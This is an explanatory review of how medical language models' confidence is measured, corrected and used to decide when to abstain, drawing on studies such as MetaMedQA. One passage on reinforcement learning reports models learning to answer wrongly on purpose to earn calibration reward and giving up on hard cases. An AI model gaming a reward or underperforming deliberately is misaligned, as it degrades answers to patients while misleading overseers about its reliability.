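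The same researchers report that GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors on MetaMedQA, 180 of them with at least 90% confidence. MetaMedQA mixes ordinary exam questions with some that have no proper answer. For 148 of the errors, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". The model made only 59 errors on the 1,096 questions that had a correct medical answer among the options.

In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, GPT-6 Sol was right on 40 of 52 difficult case descriptions, including all 23 on which its stated confidence was at least 90%. With so few cases, its true accuracy at that confidence level could be as low as 86%. Two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers did much worse. Gemma 4 12B averaged 67% confidence and was right on 40% of the cases, while Qwen3-8B averaged 61% and was right on 31%. Their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.62. The researchers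 ran both in compressed form with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt their performance. Even so, a hospital that uses a small model to keep patient data in-house can't assume that the model's stated confidence is as informative as GPT-6 Sol's.

### Token probability

On a multiple-choice question, software can read the model's scores at the moment it is about to write the letter. The model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, turn the logits of the option letters into probabilities with the softmax formula:

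pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here ℓₖ is the logit of option k, and the sum covers only the options on offer, which excludes any probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose "D" has a probability of 0.63 and the four letters together have 0.90, with the rest on tokens such as a line break. The corrected probability of "D" is then 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. Bentegeac and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted the simplest measure available to users.

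Measuring confidence by token probability requires no second message or extra output, but it does require access to the probabilities. When Bentegeac and colleagues chose their models in May 2024, they had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the suppliers did not release them. Access can also be partial. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked for the five most likely tokens at the point where GPT-6 Sol wrote its answer, but on 758 of the 915 diagnostic cases they received only one. That token covered at least 98% of the probability, but a doctor could not have seen which diagnosis came second.

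Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models on 2,522 American exam questions. The models stated their confidence in multiples of five, typically between 90 and 100. For every model, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. For GPT-4o, 98% of answers above the best token-probability cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. The researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on, so both gaps would probably be smaller on new questions.

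These cut-offs were very high. GPT-4o's best cut-off for token probability was 100% after rounding, so even 99% counted as a warning. The signal also weakened outside English. On questions from mainland China's licensing exam, Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.56.

Two years later, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found the opposite ranking with GPT-6 Sol. The table compares AUROCs from the two studies:

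| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | US medical exam | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | US medical exam | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | US medical exam | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | US medical exam | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | Difficult diagnoses | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | Research abstracts | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the research abstracts, GPT-6 Sol gave its chosen answer an average token probability of 98% but was right only 77% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 91%, which was still too high but more informative.

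One possible cause is training models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) argues that this training makes models more accurate but also inflates their confidence. If it pushes token probabilities towards 100%, those probabilities do little to distinguish safe answers from doubtful ones. The two studies don't settle the matter, because they used different questions and asked for stated confidence differently. GPT-6 Sol had to give a probability for every option, while the older models gave one number for their chosen answer.

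An earlier comparison of all three signals, on open-ended cases, found a similar shift between model generations. Token probability distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than stated confidence did for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but worse for GPT-4 and Llama 3. It would therefore be unsafe to prefer token probability for every model, and a hospital should test both signals on the model it plans to use.

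The same token score can also mean different things in different models. *TCMQA* (2026) tested models on exam questions in traditional Chinese medicine and measured the logarithmic margin by which each model favoured its chosen option. Accuracy rose with the margin in every model family, but Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 had margins as large as 20, while Qwen3.5's covered a much narrower range. Qwen2.5-14B's average margin was 9.5 higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and Qwen3.5-9B's was only 3.1 higher at similar accuracy. Qwen3.5 may still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, because shrinking every margin by the same factor would shrink the gap and leave AUROC unchanged. Since the ranges differ, a threshold chosen for one model should not be reused for another.

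### Probabilities of written answers

A written diagnosis has several tokens, so measuring a model's confidence in it requires combining their probabilities into one number. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, describe a wrong diagnosis of "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model was very unsure about "Ant", but the remaining tokens were easy to predict once it had written the first, so the average token probability was 0.754.

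To see how this can happen, suppose that "Ant" had a probability of 0.09 and the other four tokens had 0.92 each. The plain average is 0.75. Multiplying the five gives 0.06, which reflects the doubt about the first token but also penalizes long answers. Many researchers instead average the logarithms:

average log-probability = (1/T) × Σₜ log P(tₜ | question, t₁, …, tₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens. Converted back to a probability, this gives 0.58. The same answer can therefore look likely, doubtful or very unlikely, depending on the formula. Long medical terms make the problem worse because so many of their tokens merely complete a word.

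Token probability is also harder to interpret as confidence when the model reasons before answering. If a model writes three paragraphs arguing for syphilis and then "The answer is", the letter for syphilis will have a very high probability whether or not the argument is sound. That probability mostly measures how well the letter fits the preceding text. Doubt about the diagnosis is more likely to show up in the reasoning, or in a second attempt that reaches a different answer.

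### Answer agreement

A researcher measures answer agreement by asking the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answers will be almost identical and their agreement won't measure the model's confidence.

If seven of ten answers about the man with painful urination are chlamydia and three are syphilis, agreement on chlamydia is 70%. A program can measure agreement on multiple-choice questions by counting letters, but it first has to group written answers by meaning, since "chlamydia" and "infection with *Chlamydia trachomatis*" are the same diagnosis.

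*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a common way to group answers by meaning. A smaller language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other. "Chlamydial urethritis" implies "urethritis", which is inflammation of the urethra, but "urethritis" does not imply chlamydia. The two should therefore stay in separate groups, because a doctor would need to know which organism to treat.

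Researchers often summarize the groups with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ꜀ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Seven answers of chlamydia and three of syphilis give an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the other three answers were instead syphilis, gonorrhoea and herpes, agreement on chlamydia would still be 70%, but the entropy would rise to 1.36 bits. Ten identical answers give zero. The maximum depends on the number of answers: *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a range of 0 to 2.32 bits for five. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so researchers have to convert it before they can measure calibration.

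Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires only the model's text, but it multiplies the cost. Bentegeac and colleagues called repeated questioning impractical in a clinic. Current prices weaken that objection. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho paid $2.28 per 1,000 exam questions for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning. At that price, ten answers would cost about two cents per question, and a hospital could request them all at once to keep the wait short. The cost would matter more for long patient records or for a system that checks every note in a hospital.

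Testoni and Calixto compared semantic entropy with token probability and stated confidence in ten open models released between 2023 and early 2025. They had the models write answers ending in an option letter, shuffled the options each time and grouped the answers by the chosen option. Semantic entropy did best overall. With DeepSeek-R1-70B, which writes out its reasoning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for average token probability. The earlier comparison of all three signals also favoured agreement between answers, though it covered only diagnosis and treatment. Its best agreement measures had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 on diagnosis.

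Testoni and Calixto also looked for a signal in the reasoning itself that needs less computation. They counted its tokens, the model's questions to itself and its uses of "Wait", then trained a simple formula to predict correctness from these counts. With a single answer per question, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for another reasoning model, s1.1-32B, but the probability of the whole answer did just as well for s1.1-32B. The formula had a lower ECE than semantic entropy for both models, but only the formula had been trained on questions marked right or wrong.

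### Errors the model repeats

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer across repeated attempts, so it can reveal an error only if the model sometimes answers differently. If a model has learned to associate painful urination after unprotected sex with syphilis, it may answer "syphilis" ten times out of ten, and agreement will be 100% even though the answer is wrong.

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, measured how much this matters. They registered their plan in advance, tested seven open models and collected ten answers to each question. For four of their datasets, they report how well disagreement detected errors and how much accuracy improved when the models answered only the half of the questions with the most agreement:

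| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

The difference depends on how consistently the models repeated their errors. On LongHealth, average agreement was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones, so errors tended to vary from one attempt to the next. On the emergency task, it was 0.83 for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones. The models repeated their errors there almost as reliably as their correct answers, so agreement did little to distinguish between them.

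Grouping the written answers by whether they implied each other gave an AUROC of 0.692, barely above the 0.686 from grouping them with simple rules. Taking a majority vote among the ten answers changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. The ten answers were far more useful for choosing which questions to send to a doctor.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions designed to trigger such errors. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which makes a brain bleed seem likely, but the patient has no brain. The best models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored about 50%, compared with 66% for five physicians. Over 15 attempts at each question, the models repeated their answers more consistently than their accuracy justified.

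Kim and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of their physicians got wrong. In 15 attempts at each question, DeepSeek-R1 was right at most four times on eight of them and at least 11 times on nine, so it was either reliably right or reliably wrong on 17 of the 20. Because the researchers designed these questions as traps, the results can't show how often repeated errors occur in ordinary practice.

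The rheumatology study gives some idea of how a late-2026 model behaves. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning on, answered the 52 difficult cases three times and changed its answer on only six of them. It made 12 errors on the first attempt, so it must have repeated at least six of those errors in all three attempts. Agreement could not have flagged them. On the 172 exam questions, its answers never changed, so agreement could not have flagged its one disagreement with the answer key. (The key was more than a decade old and may itself have been out of date.)

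Token probability can sometimes catch a repeated error. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* notes that a model may give the same wrong answer every time and still assign a low probability to its words. This combination is unlikely when the model answers directly with a letter. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, a letter with a probability of 0.70 would appear in all ten answers only about 3% of the time. Agreement among the answers is then a rough estimate of the token probability, and generating ten answers adds little. The two signals differ more when the model reasons first or writes a long answer.

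### Differences between specialties and types of question

A confidence signal that works well on average can fail in a particular specialty. Testoni and Calixto found that the most accurate model for a specialty often did not have the most reliable semantic entropy. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. A hospital choosing between them would have to weigh about four more correct answers per 100 against less reliable confidence scores.

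Most models did best on definitions and worst on questions about procedures or operations. Their semantic entropy also separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types of question, where doctors may most want a warning. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model tuned on medical text, was the most accurate on procedures, at 72%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination there.

### Confidence during a consultation

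Exam questions give all the facts at once, while a patient may at first mention only stomach pain. Ren and colleagues turned synthetic patient records, real doctor-patient dialogues and MedQA questions into 583 consultations or reports without answer options. They gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 about 1% of each patient's information, then 20%, 40% and so on up to 100%, and asked for a diagnosis each time. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more information.

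The researchers tested Llama-3.1 with 27 ways of measuring confidence and GPT-4.1 with 11 that need only text. They first checked whether average confidence rose with accuracy. GPT-4.1's stated confidence followed accuracy closely, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three datasets. Agreement among its answers correlated with accuracy on MedQA (0.83) but hardly at all on the synthetic patients (0.11). Each correlation comes from only six stages, so small differences between methods mean little.

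A model's confidence can rise in step with its accuracy without showing which diagnoses are wrong. Suppose a model reports 40% confidence after every patient's first complaint and 90% at the end of every consultation. Its average confidence would rise with accuracy, but a doctor could not use the final figure to tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Stated confidence had some of this weakness on MedQA, where it followed accuracy closely from stage to stage but separated right from wrong diagnoses poorly. Agreement methods separated them best on MedQA, and stated confidence did so on the other two datasets.

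Early in a consultation, a model's repeated answers can agree because one disease is common in its training text. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports little more than a fever. The model may answer "flu" every time because it has seen flu most often, even though the patient has not yet given enough information to rule out a cold or pneumonia.

Even a correct diagnosis can deserve low confidence at this stage. A patient with stomach pain and fever may turn out to have food poisoning, but the same symptoms also fit appendicitis. A doctor who stopped asking questions because the model had guessed correctly would be taking a serious risk. Metrics such as AUROC would still reward the model for being confident, because they compare its confidence only with whether the diagnosis was right.

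Ren and colleagues built MedConf, a method that takes missing information into account. It looks up the suggested diagnosis in medical texts, lists the expected symptoms and marks each one as supported by what the patient has said, contradicted by it or missing. The model then gives a confidence score based on this list. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, appendicitis gets only 30 out of 100 because other important signs are still missing. On the synthetic patients, MedConf's AUROC with Llama-3.1 was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods.

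A simpler approach is to ask the model directly whether it has enough information. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) prompts the model not to answer yet, but to estimate the probability that it could answer correctly without more information. If the estimate is low, the model could ask another question or suggest a test. Like any judgement made before answering, the estimate can't show whether the eventual diagnosis is right.

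## Correcting confidence and deciding when not to answer

A hospital that finds its model overconfident can correct the confidence without retraining the model. It tests the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to build or tune it. The results show how far to lower the model's confidence, which answers to keep as possibilities, and when to pass a question to a doctor.

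### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling. It divides each option's logit, the raw score behind its probability, by a single number T, called the temperature:

pₖ(T) = exp(ℓₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Temperature also controls randomness when software generates repeated answers, but here it changes only the reported probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the method also works without logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results.

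Suppose that, for the man with painful urination, a model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to syphilis, 0.22 to chlamydia and 0.04 to each of the other two options. With T = 2, the new probabilities are the square roots of these values, 0.837, 0.469, 0.2 and 0.2, each divided by their sum of 1.706. The model still chooses syphilis, which is wrong, but its confidence in that answer drops to 0.49, while chlamydia rises to 0.27 and the other two options rise to 0.12 each.

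Researchers choose the T that minimizes the average of −log p(right option) over the held-out questions. This average is very high for a model that assigns 99% confidence to its wrong answers, so an overconfident model ends up with a T well above 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single best T exists if the model got at least one held-out question wrong. If it made no errors, the best T shrinks towards zero and every future answer gets nearly 100% confidence. A model that is right 97% of the time has about a one in five chance of making no errors on 50 held-out questions. One safeguard is to keep T at 1 or above, so that the correction never raises confidence.

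The statistician David Cox used the idea in 1958 to test whether probabilities vary too much or too little. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized it for neural networks, where it often worked better than more complicated methods.

### Why the ranking hardly changes

Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first on a question, and it barely changes the ranking of answers to different questions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that a ranking by the gap between the top two logits stays the same, because every gap shrinks by the same factor. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that a ranking by top probability also stays the same when every question has two options.

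With four options, temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns 0.60 to its top option on one question and 0.13 to each of the others, while on another question it assigns 0.55 and 0.45 to two options. At T = 2, the first answer's confidence drops to 0.41 and the second's only to 0.53, so the second now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain that such swaps can improve the ranking slightly. In their image-recognition tests, however, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the ranking about as useful as before. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking much more.

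The same limit applies to stated confidence. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, asked models questions about medical images and corrected their confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to the chance of being right. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average ECE on open-ended questions fell from 0.419 to 0.042. AUROC did not change; for Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, it was 0.710 before and after.

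Improving the ranking required new information, so Byun and colleagues measured how much slight changes to the image altered a model's answers and added this to the correction as a second signal. Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC rose to 0.771. Across all eight models and both question types, the average gain was 5.3 percentage points, though results on closed questions, such as those with yes-or-no answers, were inconsistent.

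### Conformal prediction

Instead of one answer with a confidence, a model can give a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Split conformal prediction builds such sets in four steps:

1. Take 99 held-out questions and record the probability the model gave to each right answer.
2. Score each question as 1 minus that probability, so a high score means the model gave the right answer a low probability.
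3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For each new question, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

With m held-out questions and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the cut-off is 0.85, any option with a probability of at least 0.15 stays in the set. For the man with painful urination, this leaves syphilis and chlamydia. A doctor would learn more from that pair than from "syphilis, 70%", because the pair includes the right diagnosis and suggests which tests to order.

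The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, which keeps the right answer in the set. This is true even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated.

The argument requires that one of the options be right and that the new questions resemble the held-out ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the rate can be lower for a particular specialty or for sets of a particular size.

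### A test in Arabic and English

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (November 2026) tried both methods on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, a model adapted for Arabic. The English test used 2,816 questions from MedMCQA, and the Arabic test used 4,927 from MedAraBench. Mariya read the probability of each option letter without having the models write text, and repeated the analysis over many random splits of the questions.

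| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| ECE before correction | 0.386 | 0.486 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| Fitted temperature | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| ECE after correction | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| Average share of options in a 90% set | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
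| Error rate on the most confident 20% | 9.8% | 35.4% | 44.8% | 54.3% |

Both models were badly overconfident. Qwen had more than 99% confidence in its answers to 69% of the English questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Temperature scaling with a single parameter removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error.

For Jais, this low error means little because the corrected confidence, though accurate, was nearly the same for every question. In Arabic, 98% of its answers fell into two groups with average confidence of 27% and 33%, close to the 24% expected from guessing. Jais also strongly favored option C, picking it on 60% of the Arabic questions. That share dropped to 28.5% when Mariya counted only Latin letters and ignored their Arabic equivalents, but accuracy and AUROC barely changed, so the bias toward C doesn't fully explain the weak results.

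Conformal prediction produced sets of options that included the right one at within 0.6 percentage points of the target rate in all 24 combinations of model, language, target rate and raw or corrected probabilities. However, it needed large sets to do this. Randomly chosen sets would have to keep 90% of the options to include the right one 90% of the time, and Jais's Arabic sets kept 89%. Even for Qwen in English, a quarter of the 90% sets contained every option, so they would not help a doctor choose between them. Only 23% contained a single option, and that option was right 87% of the time, slightly below the 90% rate for all sets.

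The 24 results are averages over 100 random splits, while a hospital would probably choose its cut-off only once. Mariya estimates that with a single split, Qwen's English sets could contain the right answer anywhere from 86% to 93.5% of the time. Testoni and Calixto found a similar shortfall in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a version of the method that builds sets from 20 sampled answers. The model's sets averaged 1.08 options and contained the right one 85.5% of the time, missing the 90% target in all six specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with slightly larger sets, averaging 1.18 options.

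Both models did worse in Arabic, but the study can't show that language was the cause. The Arabic and English questions come from different exams and cover different subjects, and some of the Arabic ones have five or six options.

### Choosing when to withhold an answer

A model can also abstain when its confidence is too low. The right threshold depends on two costs, both measured relative to giving a right answer: L, the cost of a wrong answer, and A, the cost of withholding one. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Answering is cheaper than withholding when

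p > 1 − A / L

Suppose passing a question to a doctor costs one unit of time and money, and a wrong answer does five units of harm. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1 − 1/5, or 80%. If a wrong answer does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 95%. On the Spanish residency exam, a blank scores three points less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores four points less, so the same formula gives a threshold of 1 − 3/4, or 25%.

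Exam designers can choose a confidence threshold for answering and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

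Qwen's English results show how much the costs matter. The table gives the cost of handling 100 questions when passing one to a doctor costs one unit:

| Questions the model answers | Wrong answers | Cost if an error costs 5 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 44 | 220 | 878 |
| The most confident 40 | 8.7 | 103 | 234 |
| The most confident 20 | 2.0 | 90 | 119 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

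If an error costs five units, the best of these policies is to let the model answer 20 questions, which costs a tenth less than sending every question to a doctor. Only about 66% of the next 20 answers are right, well below the 80% threshold. If an error costs 20 units, the best policy is to send every question to a doctor.

A threshold chosen by weighing wrong answers against withheld ones works only if the confidence is calibrated. With an 80% threshold on raw confidence, Qwen would give all the answers it rated above 99%, a third of which were wrong. After temperature scaling, only 12% of its English answers in one random split had confidence above 80%, and 92% of those were right.

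A hospital can also choose a threshold directly from held-out results, by finding the confidence level above which few enough answers were wrong. It should leave a margin for chance, because a model that made no errors on 100 held-out answers above the threshold could still have a true error rate of about 3% there.

Using a single threshold also treats all errors as equally harmful. Mistaking chlamydia for syphilis may mean a second course of antibiotics, while sending home someone with appendicitis can be fatal. A hospital could reasonably require much higher confidence before a model rules out an emergency than before it names the cause of a mild infection.

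### Training models to report honest confidence

Another approach is to change the model itself. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a high reward. After each answer, the model reports a confidence p and receives

- log(p) if the answer is right
- log(1 − p) if it is wrong

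Confidence of 95% earns almost the maximum reward of zero when the answer is right, but −3.0 when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum. Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers the average score. If the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average score of −0.61, compared with −0.93 for reporting 95% and −0.69 for reporting 50%. Since log(0) is undefined, the researchers treat any value below 0.001 as 0.001.

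Training Llama 3 8B on general trivia, using confidence ratings from 0 to 10, improved its calibration on MedQA without any medical training. Its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. Temperature scaling might have matched the improvement in ECE with far less computation, so the rise in AUROC is the stronger argument for this training, although 0.66 is still low.

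In that experiment, training affected only the confidence rating, because the model had already written its answer. Using the same reward to train the answers as well could teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.67 if the model reports 60% confidence, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets the maximum reward, which is zero. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model in this way on general questions, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

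They prevented this by also rewarding correctness. One scheme gives 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. If p equals the model's actual chance of being right, q, the average reward is q², which always rises with q. However, doubling the weight on confidence halved accuracy on the hardest questions in one dataset, from 20% to 10%, while accuracy on the easiest fell from 63% to 53%. A medical model trained with such a reward could look well calibrated because it had stopped trying to solve difficult cases.

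*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic reward in a system that orders tests before making a diagnosis. One part of the system proposes a diagnosis with a confidence. Another part uses both to either request a test, such as an ultrasound, or give a final diagnosis. The researchers trained and tested the system on the records of 2,400 hospital patients with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis.

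Training lowered the ECE of the proposed diagnoses from 0.069 to 0.037. Average accuracy across the four diseases rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, and the average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. It's unclear how much of this improvement came from better confidence, because the researchers also trained the system to diagnose correctly and to avoid expensive tests. They report no AUROC for its confidence. The system had access only to the tests that doctors had ordered for each patient, so the study can't show whether a different test would have been better.

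### New specialties, languages and patients

All these corrections rely on the model's future errors resembling its past ones, which may not hold across languages. Going by Mariya's temperatures, a hospital that corrected Qwen with the English value of 8.7 would probably leave it overconfident on the Arabic questions, where the best value was 10.9.

Coverage can vary by specialty even when the overall rate is on target. Qwen's 90% sets contained the right answer for only 81% of English microbiology questions and 78% of Arabic surgery questions. These groups had 74 and 128 questions, so chance may explain part of the shortfall. A hospital could use a separate cut-off for each specialty, but it would need enough held-out questions for each. With 100 questions per specialty, the true rate would typically differ from 90% by two or three points.

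A change of patients can do much more damage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested statistical models that predict kidney disease (not language models) on patients from a different source. The share of their conformal sets that contained the right answer fell to 22–25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so most of these confident-looking answers were wrong. The study recommends monitoring this share as an alarm, but a hospital can calculate it only after learning which patients have the disease.

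Abstention can also become less reliable on unfamiliar data. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer-detection model on data from a new hospital system and found that withholding its least confident answers separated easy cases from hard ones less effectively. Training for calibrated confidence also carries over imperfectly to medical questions. The Llama model that had an ECE of 0.115 on MedQA had an ECE of 0.023 on the kind of trivia it was trained on.

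Smaller changes in the questions may be manageable. Byun and colleagues fitted their two-signal correction on one set of medical image questions and applied it to others, and the choice of set made little difference. They needed only about 100 to 200 labelled examples for stable results, so refitting for a new clinic could be practical. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to held-out questions that resemble the new ones. This brought the rate closer to its target than the standard method did on a broad set of exam questions, but it can't help much if none of the held-out questions are similar.

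The harms that determine an abstention threshold also vary from place to place. In a hospital where a doctor can check an answer within minutes, withholding it may do a twentieth as much harm as a wrong answer, which gives a confidence threshold of 95%. In a remote clinic where the patient would wait three weeks for a doctor, withholding it might do half as much harm as a wrong answer, so the threshold would be 50% for the same model and question.

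## Medical questions with no correct answer on offer

A confidence threshold can only be used to give or withhold a model's answer, and conformal prediction assumes that one of the listed options is right. In practice, the right diagnosis may be one that nobody has listed, or it may depend on a test that nobody has run.

To see how models respond, researchers alter exam questions so that they have no right medical answer, or give the model a way to decline. The table applies four common changes to the question about the man with painful urination:

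| Change | Altered question | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the right option | "None of the above" replaces chlamydia | "None of the above" |
| Add a way to decline | "I don't know" joins the four options | Chlamydia, or "I don't know" if unsure |
| Withhold facts | The urine culture and the recent sex are missing | "Not enough information" |
| Invent the subject | The pain comes from an organ that doesn't exist | "I don't know" |

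Choosing "None of the above" requires enough medical knowledge to rule out lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Medical knowledge helps much less with the invented organ, where the model has to recognize that the organ is unknown and decline to answer.

### MetaMedQA

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, combined these changes in a test called MetaMedQA. It has 1,373 questions, most of them from MedQA. Each question offers four medical options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

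| Type of question | Number | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam questions | 1,096 | A medical option |
| Exam questions with no right medical option | 115 | "None of the above" |
| Malformed exam questions, such as some that refer to a missing image | 62 | "I don't know or cannot answer" |
| Questions about the Glianorex, an imaginary organ | 100 | "I don't know or cannot answer" |

The researchers tested twelve models on three measures. Confidence-based accuracy relates a model's accuracy to its stated confidence. Missing-answer recall is the share of the 115 questions on which the model chooses "None of the above". Unknown recall is the share of the 162 unanswerable questions on which the model chooses "I don't know".

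All twelve models gave confident answers even when the right option was absent. GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of all questions, but its missing-answer recall was 46.1% and its unknown recall only 3.7%, or six questions out of 162. Choosing at random among the six options would have got about 27 right. Griot and colleagues concluded that current models lack the metacognition that medical reasoning requires.

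The models failed the test, but that doesn't show they lacked the ability to recognize unanswerable questions. When the prompt warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, its unknown recall rose to between 44.4% and 51.8%. The warning added no medical knowledge, so a large part of the original failure, though probably not more than half, must have come from how the model interpreted the task. However, GPT-4o still missed about half of the unanswerable questions after the warning, which few patients would think to give.

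*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes MetaMedQA, scores it only by overall accuracy. That score doesn't show whether a model recognizes when it can't answer a question, because a model that never chose "I don't know" could still score 88%.

### One ability or several

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a May 2026 response to Griot and colleagues, argues that metacognition consists of several abilities rather than one. A model might be good at giving its wrong answers lower confidence but bad at noticing that the right option is missing, or the reverse.

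The study tested two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5.5, on all 1,373 questions. Each model gave an answer, a numerical confidence and a judgement of whether it needed more information. The smaller gpt-4.1-nano averaged 79.7% confidence, with an ECE of 0.276 and a Brier score of 0.318. gpt-5.5 averaged 91.2% confidence, with an ECE of 0.062 and a Brier score of 0.112, but its average confidence was still high when it was wrong.

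Two models from one company are a small sample, and gpt-5.5 did better on every measure, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the abilities come apart. The case is stronger with the results that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho obtained for GPT-6 Sol and the decision model Jev:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Missing-answer recall | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 0.582 | 19.1% | 25.9% |
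| GPT-4o, no warning | 73.3% | – | 46.1% | 3.7% |
| Jev | 74.8% | 0.845 | 53.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 80.7% | 0.818 | 69.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 82.7% | 0.801 | 73.9% | 8.6% |
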